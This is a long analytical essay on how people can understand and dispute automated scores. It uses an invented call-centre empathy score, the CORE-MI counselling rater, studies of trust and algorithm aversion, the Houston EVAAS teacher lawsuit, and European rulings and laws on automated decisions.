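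Users need to check an AI's output even when they trust it more. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each patient, they made an initial diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's suggestion and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent when it was higher.

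The doctors' trust changed with experience and was not randomly assigned, so other factors may explain part of these differences. A doctor who had just seen the AI make several mistakes would trust it less and might also be thinking harder. But the results show why a trust rating alone is weak evidence of whether a display works. Any change that only makes people more trusting is likely to reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

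### Whether lower trust is a cost or a correction

Satisfied users rated the mood meter 1.4 points lower when they saw coloured words. One could see this as a drawback of showing the measurement. A prediction that adds up dozens of words may be reasonable even if a few of the weights look silly, since some of the errors cancel out. People tend to remember the silly ones, as did the participant who couldn't overlook "isolated". A call-centre agent who finds one miscounted interruption may likewise dismiss ten that were real. If users then abandon a useful tool, they lose its help, as the doctors did when they rejected correct diagnoses.

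But the lower rating can also be a correction. People who saw only the gauge and agreed with it gave it almost the maximum rating, although it accounted for only a quarter of the variation in mood. They had seen it work once, which is weak evidence that it works in general. The model's failure to recognise "not thrilled" as negative will affect other texts too, so anyone who has seen that mistake knows more about future scores. Even with the coloured words, the predicted rating was 5.6 out of 7, which is still generous.

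Coloured words also raised the rating among people who strongly disagreed with the result. Springer and Whittaker write that the words "compressed" people's perceptions of accuracy. Someone who has seen only one score from a mediocre meter should probably have a fairly moderate opinion of it, whether or not that score was right, so both groups moved in the right direction. The higher rating might still be too forgiving, since understanding a meter's mistakes doesn't make it more accurate.

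The case for treating the loss of trust as a correction seems stronger for the mood meter, because Springer and Whittaker tested it against people's own ratings and found it weak. For Kizilcec's peer grades, the question is open until somebody compares the adjusted grades with an instructor's. Doctors who lost trust in the hospital's care algorithm after learning that it predicted cost would have been right. Nobody can decide whether a loss of trust is harmful without some evidence about the score's validity, so an interface that shows how a score is built should include that evidence where it exists.

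The choice between these views affects design. Springer and Whittaker suggest "selective transparency", in which a system explains a score only when it detects that the score has surprised someone. This would avoid undermining satisfied users' confidence, but it shares the weakness of progressive disclosure, because people who are content with a faulty score would never see a reason to doubt it. They partly recognise this problem, writing that designers may need to expose a user's false beliefs and that a doctor using a decision aid should sometimes have their confidence shaken.

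Srinivasan and Thomason tried almost the opposite policy. When people's trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when their trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In experiments with doctors and with members of the public answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved decision accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. The system depended on people reporting their trust after every decision. The researchers could not reliably predict trust from behaviour, so a commercial tool would have to keep asking or give everyone the reasons for doubt.

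Newer models make the problem harder to see. A language model would interpret "not thrilled" correctly, and people who assumed that a similar product considered context, as some did with the plain gauge, would now often be right. But the model's written reasons may leave out what affected the score, and they are less likely than a green "thrilled" to contain an obvious mistake. They might therefore keep people's trust high whether or not the score is valid, though none of these experiments tested that.

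A supplier could test whether its display informs people or just reassures them by attaching it to two versions of a score, one known to be good and one deliberately made worse. The display should lower trust in the worse version but not in the good one. Lim and Dey's comparison of applications with high and low certainty came close to this test. Counting how many wrong scores people reject and how many right ones they accept would be even better. For a quality such as empathy, that requires agreement on which scores are wrong, and the person scored may not accept the firm's answer.

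## Ways for users to dispute a score

An agent may dispute a score because they think the software miscounted something, or for a reason that a recount couldn't fix. For example, an agent whose call scored 33 on the invented empathy score, 12 points short of a pass, could dispute the result on four grounds. Each requires different information on the screen and a different person to decide.

| Disagreement | The agent's case | What the agent needs to see | Who can settle it |
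|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The customer made two of the five interruptions, so the score should be 39 | The count, with links to the recording | Anyone who listens to the call |
| Wrong rule | Silence should not count, because agents have to wait for records to load, so the score should be 43 | The formula and each input's contribution | Whoever sets the formula, at the firm or its supplier |
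| Wrong construct | Phrases, interruptions and silences don't measure empathy | The proxies, what the firm means by empathy, and any comparison with trained listeners | Trained listeners, once the firm has said what it means by empathy |
| Wrong use | A score like this should not set anyone's pay | Who receives the score and what they do with it | Management, alone or in negotiation with staff |

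Correcting only the interruptions or only the silence would leave the call below the pass mark of 45, but correcting both would raise its score to 49. A complaints process that handles only one kind of error could therefore uphold the agent's complaint without changing the fail.

Changing a rule affects everyone's score, whereas correcting an input affects only one. Without the silence term, the average call at this centre would score 56 instead of 51, and the firm would have to consider whether 45 was still the right pass mark. One slow computer is a weak reason to change the rule. The agent would have a far stronger case with figures on how many long silences across the centre happen while a record loads, but only the firm can collect them.

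It isn't always clear whether a complaint disputes the count or the rule behind it. If the software counts any speech over the customer as an interruption, an agent who said "mm-hm" while the customer was talking did interrupt by that definition. An agent who objects to that count is disputing the rule, since the software applied it correctly.

Trained listeners can test the third complaint by rating a few hundred calls. If they agree with one another but not with the software, the agent was right. If they can't agree on what empathy requires, the firm has to define it first. The recording contains no evidence for or against the fourth complaint, because the score could measure empathy well and still be a poor basis for pay, for instance because a few agents take all the bereavement calls.

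### CORE-MI and the idea of legibility

The best-documented attempt to design for such disputes is CORE-MI, the research system that rates recorded counselling sessions. It assesses motivational interviewing, a style of counselling common in addiction treatment, in which the counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change. Trained people normally do this rating by ear, which takes so much training and time that most sessions are never rated. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a rater needs about three months of training and then up to two hours to rate a 20-minute session.

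*Designing Contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) explains the thinking behind the interface. The researchers argued that a system that evaluates people should be *contestable*, meaning that those people can challenge its ratings. They also preferred *legibility* to transparency. Publishing every weight in the model would make it transparent, but a counsellor could do nothing with the weights. A rating is legible if the counsellor can follow the reasoning behind it well enough to object to a particular step. The designers therefore wanted users to be able to break a summary score into its parts and trace each part to what somebody said in the session. They also wanted to let users record disagreements, and to introduce the system gradually among experts who would notice mistakes.

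The software works out who spoke when, transcribes the speech, decides which voice is the counsellor's and labels each of the counsellor's utterances. Many of the labels concern questions and reflections. A reflection restates what the client has said. If a client says the court sent them, "That's why you're here" is a simple reflection, while "This wasn't your choice to be here" is a complex one because it adds meaning.

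The overall fidelity score runs from 0 to 12. A counsellor gets one point for reaching a basic standard, or two for an advanced one, on each of six measures.

| Measure | How the software calculates it | What lies behind it in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | A model rates the whole session from 1 to 5, using its words and short phrases | No labelled lines |
| Spirit of motivational interviewing | The average of three similar ratings: drawing out the client's wish to change, working as partners, and respecting the client's choices | No labelled lines |
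| Reflections per question | Counts labels | Labelled lines |
| Open questions as a share of all questions | Counts labels | Labelled lines |
| Complex reflections as a share of all reflections | Counts labels | Lines labelled only "reflection" |
| Adherence | The share of utterances that use techniques the method recommends | Labelled lines |

A timeline shows the two speakers' turns in different colours. Pointing at a turn brings up its words and, if the turn is the counsellor's, its labels. Suppose a report gives a counsellor 40 per cent for open questions because the software counted four out of ten as open. The counsellor checks the timeline and finds that the software labelled "Tell me about your family" as a closed question. The coding scheme counts that sentence as open, so the right figure is 50 per cent. The counsellor can attach a note to that moment for a supervisor, but somebody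 still has to read the note and decide whether the label should change.

Other measures are harder to trace. Flemotomos and colleagues merged simple and complex reflections into one label on the timeline because the software often confused them, but the report still gives the share of complex reflections. A counsellor can therefore see that the share is low, but not which reflections were counted as complex. The empathy rating is even harder to trace because a separate model calculates it from the client's words as well as the counsellor's.

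One of the labels also gives counsellors a good reason to dispute a rule. Adherence is supposed to reward advice given with the client's permission, but the software sorts utterances into only nine groups, and its group for discouraged behaviour includes advice given with or without permission. "Would it be all right if I suggested something?" is therefore grouped with "Get out there and find a job", and a counsellor who asked first would get no credit for it even if the software labelled every utterance accurately.

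### How 21 counsellors reacted

In *It's hard to argue with a computer*, Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018) asked 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors to conduct a mock session, showed them the resulting CORE-MI report and interviewed them about it. The novices seemed willing to accept their ratings because they considered them objective. The experienced counsellors were more likely to question a rating that didn't match their own view of the session.

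Experienced counsellors may question more ratings because they can recognise wrong ones, or because they are overconfident. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Interviews can't show which explanation fits the counsellors. To find out, researchers would need to have trained coders rate the same sessions, then compare the disputed ratings with the coders' ratings to see whether they were wrong.

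The novices' tendency to accept what the tool shows them is a bigger problem for a design that relies on users to object. All 21 counsellors thought the tool could help with feedback and supervision, particularly in conversations between trainees and supervisors, so many of its users would be novices. Some counsellors also had difficulty working out what the measures meant, although ten praised the clean, simple layout. Four worried that the tool could be misused in workplaces, a concern that a timeline cannot address.

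The mock sessions lasted ten minutes, and more than 80 per cent of the 21 participants said that the tool was easy to use and that they intended to adopt it, according to the review *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*. Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* calls the results "overwhelmingly positive" and reports an accuracy of about 90 per cent compared with a human expert. Hirsch, who led the study, still urged therapists to speak up when they disagreed with a rating.

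Several of the people behind CORE-MI had a financial interest in its success. Flemotomos and colleagues disclose that Hirsch, Tanana, Imel, Atkins and Narayanan co-founded and partly own Lyssn, a company that makes tools for assessing therapy. Sarah Lord, another team member, also holds a stake. This is a reason to discount the praise somewhat, especially since people may be polite about a tool when they talk to its makers. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding about novices, which doesn't make the product look good.

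### CORE-MI in a working clinic

A ten-minute mock session is an easy test. Flemotomos and colleagues later ran the system at a university counselling centre, where it received 5,097 recordings from September 2017 to March 2020. They compared its output with human labels for some of the sessions.

The software attributed 7 to 8 per cent of the speech to the wrong person on average, but more than 45 per cent in a few sessions. In seven of the 112 test sessions, it swapped the client and the counsellor. A counsellor who read the transcript of such a session would notice the swap at once, but would not notice it from the score alone.

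The system catches some of these errors itself. If a recording fails its checks, for example because one speaker has less than a tenth of the talk, the system withholds the report and displays an error message. About one recording in six failed, including some that weren't therapy sessions. Refusing to give a score is a good response to bad input, but a session could pass the checks even if the system had thoroughly mixed up the two voices, as long as it gave each a reasonable share of the talk.

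An earlier system for rating empathy, described in *Rate My Therapist* (Xiao, Imel and colleagues, 2015), had no such safeguard against one common failure. The software correctly identified which speaker was the counsellor in only 75.5 per cent of sessions, and it treated everything said in the remaining sessions as the counsellor's words. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings, so anyone who looked only at that figure would not have suspected that the system was crediting some counsellors with their clients' sentences.

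Even with an accurate transcript from a human typist, CORE-MI was much better at some labels than others. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when software misses real cases and when it labels things wrongly. CORE-MI's F1 score was about 0.8 for open questions but only 0.16 and 0.27, in two sets of sessions, for the discouraged behaviours. A counsellor who lectures or confronts clients will therefore often get no label for it, and so will have no label to dispute.

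The clinic data also show which disputes could have a definite answer. Flemotomos and colleagues had three trained coders label sessions, with some sessions labelled by two or all three, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coders reached 0.95 on open questions, 0.48 on complex reflections and 0.27 on simple ones. A third person can therefore almost always settle a disagreement between a counsellor and the software about whether a question was open, but the answer on a reflection may depend on who is asked. For the empathy rating the alpha was 0.53, but no two coders differed by more than one point out of five. Coders could therefore settle a dispute from a counsellor who was given a 2 and believes they earned a 4, but probably not from one who was given a 3 and wants a 4.

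### What the counsellor knows and the software does not

Some objections rely on facts that no recording contains, such as that a client had arrived drunk, or that the counsellor was silent because of something the client had disclosed a month earlier. The conversation itself can show how a word is being used. *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes a scale on which therapists earn marks for setting and reviewing "homework", meaning tasks for the client to do between sessions. In one session with a low mark, the word referred to children's schoolwork. Software that reads the whole conversation can learn this distinction, and current language models would have little trouble with it.

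Adding context to the model can create new grounds for dispute. The same researchers improved their predictions by including the clinic where a session took place, the type of client and how long ago the therapist had trained. Two therapists who said exactly the same words could then receive different scores because they worked at different clinics. Including the clinic makes sense for predicting a human rater's score, since standards vary between clinics, but a therapist could fairly object that the score was supposed to be about the session.

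A practitioner can also do the right thing in a session but do it badly. da Silva and colleagues describe software that detects whether a crisis counsellor assessed a caller's risk of suicide, and point out that this is different from judging whether the assessment was adequate. A tick beside "risk assessed" could be accurate even if the assessment would appall a supervisor who knew the caller.

Users still need ways to dispute the scores of newer systems. In a University of Toronto thesis, Ali used GPT-4.1 to label counsellors' utterances with 19 categories from the same family of codes that CORE-MI uses. It matched experts' labels 70 per cent of the time, with an average F1 of 0.42 across the categories. The labels nevertheless predicted the quality of whole sessions with 87 per cent accuracy on a widely used set of transcripts. A counsellor who checked every line would find many labels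 to correct, but most of the corrections might not change the overall verdict. Stronger models than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, may make fewer mistakes.

Lilan, Mochama and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*, tested shamiriAI in Kenya, where young people with brief training run group sessions in secondary schools. A language model rated 52 sessions on six qualities, from 1 to 7. Its ratings averaged 5.14, compared with 5.93 for human supervisors. The gap was widest on whether the session leader had covered the required content. The researchers attribute the model's low marks on that quality and on clarity to misaligned prompts and interpretations of the rubric.

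The session leaders were well placed to notice this because they knew what they had covered. But the reports went only to their supervisors, who passed on the feedback in weekly meetings. This may protect session leaders from a wrong rating if the supervisor recognises the error, but supervisors usually had no time to listen to whole recordings, which was why the tool was built. A leader who hears "you left things out" may also not know that the criticism came from a machine, or which passage to point to in reply.

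### Negotiating with a tutoring program

Education researchers have built programs that respond directly to a user's objection. Tutoring software keeps a *learner model*, a running estimate of what a student knows, and uses it to choose the next exercise. An *open* learner model is visible to the student. With a *negotiated* model, the student also enters their own estimate, and the program has a procedure for handling any difference between the two estimates.

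*Did I Say What I Think I Said, and Do You Agree with Me?* (Bull and Pain, 1995) describes Mr Collins, a program that taught pronoun placement in European Portuguese. For each grammar rule, the program stored the student's confidence and its own estimate, based on the student's recent answers. When the two differed, the student could use menus to ask for the evidence, accept the program's figure, stand by their own or take a short test to prove they knew the rule. If the two still differed, the program kept both figures.

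*STyLE-OLM* (Dimitrova, 2003) replaced menus with a shared diagram of concepts, on which the learner and the program took turns making and questioning statements. In a small evaluation, these exchanges gave the program a more accurate model of the learners and prompted them to think about what they knew. *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models* (Kerly and Bull, 2008) compared primary-school children who could only look at the program's model of their knowledge with others who could also discuss it with a chatbot. Both groups got better at judging their own knowledge, and the chatbot group improved more.

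These negotiations were easier than a dispute about a call for two reasons. A student who claims to know a rule can answer another question on it, but an agent can't redo a call. Students also gain little by exaggerating, because the program will then give them exercises that are too hard, while an agent whose pay depends on the score has much to gain.

Keeping both the software's score and the agent's would work well in a call centre. Until somebody listened to the call, the record could show "software: 33; agent: 39, two interruptions were the customer's". A manager who opened it would know that the score was in doubt and what to check. Keeping both would also prevent the software's score from being accepted just because nobody had time to review the call.

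### Adjustable scores and controls that do nothing

A firm could let people change a score themselves instead of disputing it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested how this affects people's willingness to use an algorithm. Participants predicted how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100, and earned more for better predictions. They could use their own judgement or a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average.

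In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76 per cent chose it. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
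| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 points | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 points | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 points | 71% | 5.0 |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model. The greater accuracy doesn't show that their adjustments helped. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse.

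The table suggests that letting people adjust a forecast slightly can persuade them to use a good model, but such an adjustment would do little to correct a bad score. Participants found a two-point adjustment almost as attractive as a ten-point one, although it could barely reduce errors that averaged 17.5. If agents react in the same way, a firm could win their acceptance by letting them move their scores by two points. The agent with 33 would get 35 and still fail, and the software would go on attributing customers' interruptions to agents. Agents would also not have to give a reason for an adjustment, so the firm would learn nothing from it. The comparison is limited, though, because the participants were predicting strangers' results and had no personal stake in any one prediction.

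A control might please people even if it does nothing. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that supposedly filtered a Twitter feed by popularity but actually shuffled it. They rated their satisfaction with the feed about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people with no slider did. Participants easily found reasons why posts that contradicted the setting still fitted it, much as users of the random mood meter explained away its errors.

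*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on a larger sample, 762 people from a representative American panel, and found a much smaller effect. The equivalent gain was 0.13 points, and very probably below 0.45. Fewer than a third of the people given a fake slider touched it, and among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose only from 8 to 12 per cent. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, which copied more of the original conditions, found a similarly small effect. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments on a related question, with 10,825 participants, and found that choosing between equivalent options rarely makes people feel more likely to get the outcome they want.

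A "dispute this score" button that does nothing therefore seems unlikely to keep call-centre staff happy for long. They would also notice that their scores never changed, whereas Hsu and colleagues' participants browsed for just a minute. A firm can show that its button works by publishing how many disputes of each kind it receives, how many succeed and how long they take.

### Whether people will overturn correct scores

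The main objection to a right to dispute scores is that people will use it to get rid of accurate ones. Some evidence supports this. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when the algorithm performs better overall.

But disputing a score is different from overruling it, since someone else decides. Suppose that 20 agents fail, 15 of them rightly and five wrongly. If agents could cancel their own fails, all 20 would probably do so, and there would be 15 wrong results instead of five. If all 20 complain to a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer will on average leave 0.5 wrong fails in place and overturn 1.5 right ones, which makes two errors. With a reviewer who is right only 75 per cent of the time, the figures are 1.25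 and 3.75, and the review has achieved nothing. In general, if the two kinds of error matter equally, review reduces errors when

reviewer's accuracy > share of disputed scores that were right

Here that share is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Showing agents the evidence can lower it. If 12 of the 15 agents who were rightly failed listen to their interruptions and decide not to complain, only three of the eight remaining disputed scores are right, and a reviewer needs to be right 37.5 per cent of the time. So the objection is weakest when agents can check the score before they dispute it.

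It is also weaker for some kinds of dispute than for others. A reviewer listening to a call can nearly always tell who interrupted whom, but may be no better than the software at deciding whether the call deserved a 3 or a 4 for empathy. A firm might reasonably decline to review differences that small. Complaints about the scoring rules or how scores are used don't overturn individual scores, and a firm that rejects them because the agent's score was calculated correctly has misunderstood them.

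Reviewers should ideally rate the call before they see the software's score. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first adjustment experiment, people who saw the model's prediction and could change it freely ended up 8 points from it on average, while those who predicted without seeing it ended up 19 points away. Staying close to the model helped them because the model was good. A reviewer who first sees a disputed score of 33 will probably stay close to it too, which defeats the purpose of the review.

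Disputes can favour agents who complain even when every successful complaint is justified, because agents will report only the errors that lower their scores. The counting errors in the invented score are typically about 7.5 points. If they follow a bell curve and an agent gets all the unfavourable ones corrected, that agent's average rises by 7.5/√(2π), or about 3 points, above what it should be. The scores are still closer to the truth than before, but an agent who complains now has a 3-point advantage over an equally good colleague who doesn't. If novices elsewhere are like the ten who tried CORE-MI, they will often be the ones who don't complain. A firm can reduce the advantage by rechecking the whole call whenever someone disputes part of it, and by having reviewers listen to a random sample of undisputed calls.

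## Who must answer for a score

A manager at the invented call centre opens an agent's score of 33. The display shows the formula, the error margin and links to the recording. The manager reads all of it, cuts the agent's bonus and tells nobody why. The display has worked, because the manager knows exactly what the number counts. But nobody has made the manager give a reason, and the agent may not know that anyone looked at the score.

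Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the future*, make a similar distinction for automated homes. *Computational accountability* concerns whether people can follow what a system does, and *social accountability* concerns whether its behaviour fits social norms. In one story they drafted, a man called Donald finds his car gone. A voice from his speakers explains that his home system has sent the car for recycling because of its emissions and ordered him a bike. Donald could follow every step and still object that nobody had agreed to it.

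In the later sense of accountability, an organisation has to justify what it does to people who can question it and impose consequences. The 2001 sense, in which people can see who is acting on them, is a precondition, because an agent can't question a manager they don't know about. For a workplace score, the measured person needs to know four things:

- *Who has access.* This may include a team leader, the personnel department, the software supplier and the company whose customers are calling.
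- *For what purpose.* The firm has to state this in writing, and say whether the score can affect pay or dismissal.
- *Who can change the result.* One person may be able to correct a miscounted interruption, while only the supplier can change the formula and only a director can restore the bonus.
- *How people have used it.* A dated log can show who opened the score, which version of the software produced it and what decision followed.

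A log also lets others test the common defence that a score is only one factor. Suppose 40 of 200 agents fall below the pass mark. If 38 of them lose their bonus and only four of the other 160 do, managers are probably following the score. But they might have reached the same decisions by listening to the calls, so an auditor would next look at cases where a supervisor's own notes disagreed with the software.

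### How measured workers see these systems

Drivers and couriers who work through apps have long been given scores that other people use. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), Human Rights Watch researchers Simet and Bacciarelli describe a survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, were later cleared of wrongdoing after losing access to work. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the share among all drivers could be lower.

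In the organisation's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. The British call-centre representatives whom Pannini and Benassi interviewed complained instead that they couldn't tell whether tone or accent counted towards their scores.

Some counsellors who liked CORE-MI for supervision still feared that it could be misused at work. This suggests that people judge a measurement partly by who will read it and what that person can do to them.

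### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district in Texas rated teachers partly with EVAAS, the value-added model that estimates a teacher's effect on students' test scores. US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) sets out how the district used it. SAS, a private software company, compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and then calculated

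Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error of that score

An index of 2 or more put a teacher in the top of five bands, and one below −2 put them in the bottom band. A teacher with an EVAAS score of −3 and a standard error of 1.49 would have an index of −2.01 and be in the bottom band. With a standard error of 1.51, the index would be −1.99 and the teacher would be one band higher, although the difference is meaningless.

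Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective. Over three school years it "exited" 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 per cent of those teachers. The district also judged principals by its progress towards this goal.

Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report, and a list of their students with the share of teaching time credited to them. They didn't receive the equations, the software or the full set of test scores. SAS also withheld its methods from the district, which neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to check them. An expert for the teachers had far more access than any teacher but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

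Nobody in this chain could tell a teacher whether a score was right. The principal got the number from the district, the district got it from SAS, and SAS owed the teachers no explanation. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but told teachers that it couldn't correct one score by itself. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's results.

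The teachers' union and nine teachers sued for a court order to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts. They did not seek damages. In May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on the district's request for summary judgment, which is a win without a trial. He denied the request on one claim and granted it on the rest.

The surviving claim was about *procedural due process*, the constitutional rule that the state must follow a fair procedure before it deprives someone of life, liberty or property. Many of the teachers had a protected right to their jobs. On the evidence so far, Smith wrote, they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The opinion relies on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed for drug use after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the controllers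 couldn't arrange their own test of the samples, and a description of the laboratory's general methods was not an adequate substitute.

The teachers lost their claims that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, that the rules were too vague, and that the system denied them equal protection. Smith treated the accuracy of the calculation as part of the due-process claim, separate from the question of whether EVAAS measured effectiveness. On that question, a government has to meet only a very low legal standard and may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results".

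The court therefore didn't find EVAAS invalid, order the district to stop using it, or make SAS reveal its methods. If the district had published every equation and test score, it might have met the surviving objection and kept using a poor measure.

American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district settled the case before trial in October 2017, agreeing to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees. The national teachers' union, AFT, describes the promise more narrowly, as a restriction on the use of value-added measures. The district, which had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals. The panel may have been the more useful concession, since it can ask whether test scores are a good measure of teaching,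 which the court would barely consider.

The due-process test behind the ruling is an American rule that is still in force and predates all of this software. In the federal Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, a public school dismissing a teacher with a protected job must give the cause in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. It must also provide the names and testimony of the witnesses, and a timely hearing before an apparently impartial tribunal with some academic expertise. The rule restrains the state as an employer, so an agent at a private call centre in Houston can't use it.

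### What European law requires

European data-protection law also covers private companies. The dispute in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its assessment, it told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

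The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this requirement, but the parties disagreed about what the company had to disclose. An expert for a Vienna court proposed disclosing the data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which people receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of other scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

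The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could do nothing with it. If the company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

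The Court interpreted the law and left the court in Vienna to decide CK's case. For the invented empathy score, the "why not" answer would probably meet much of the standard, because it names a change that would have led to a pass. For a score from a language model, a firm could hand over billions of weights without explaining how the model reached the score.

This right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm could try to avoid it by having a manager approve each score with a click. The Court had already made that harder for credit scores in the SCHUFA case of 2023. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The same reasoning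 could apply to a supplier whose scores decide whom an employer dismisses, and a log of how the employer used the scores would be the obvious evidence. British courts no longer have to follow new rulings of the Court of Justice, so the agents whom Pannini and Benassi surveyed can't rely on these cases directly.

Regulators have begun to enforce limits on automated decisions about workers. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that drivers with low customer ratings could be suspended automatically, and those with persistently low ratings permanently deactivated, without adequate human review. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and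 covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

A newer law gives such workers more specific rights. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, platforms must tell workers what data their systems monitor, why, and who receives it. For automated decisions, they must disclose the main parameters, the relative importance of each and how the worker's behaviour affects the result. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers also have the right to human review of significant decisions and the right to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

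These rights depend on national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all other member states missed it, and that unions warn some plan to weaken existing labour laws. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have put parts of the directive into law. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three, without Lithuania, and found that eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Court of Justice can fine states that miss such deadlines, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delay over a directive on whistle-blowers.

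The directive also forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Most call-centre agents are ordinary employees, so they must rely instead on the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the European Commission interprets the ban as limited to such data. An employer therefore may not use software that infers an agent's anger from the sound of their voice, but the ban probably doesn't cover inferring it from a transcript. A supplier of empathy scores can also argue that it rates agents' words rather than their feelings.

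The Act treats software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. Suppliers must build it to keep logs. Employers must keep those logs for at least six months, appoint competent people to oversee the software, and inform workers before using it. These duties would provide much of the missing record of use, but they don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The ban on inferring emotions remains in force.

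### Reasons for keeping a measure secret

Employers and suppliers have reasons not to disclose how a score works. One is that people will game it, for example by adding the three stock apologies worth 12 points on the invented score.

Secrecy is a weak defence against this, because people adapt to scores they only partly understand, as drivers do when they accept unsafe rides. It can also make comparisons less fair. Suppose half the agents guess that apologies count and gain 12 points over colleagues who handle calls equally well. If the firm instead publishes the formula and everyone adds apologies, the ranking hardly changes, although the scores become a worse guide to empathy. The lasting remedy is a measure that agents can't raise with stock phrases, such as trained listeners' ratings of unpredictably chosen calls.

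The objection is stronger for fraud. Uber's system also suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and publishing the exact warning signs would help fraudsters avoid detection. But a platform can keep its detection rules private and still show an accused driver the trips in question before closing the account.

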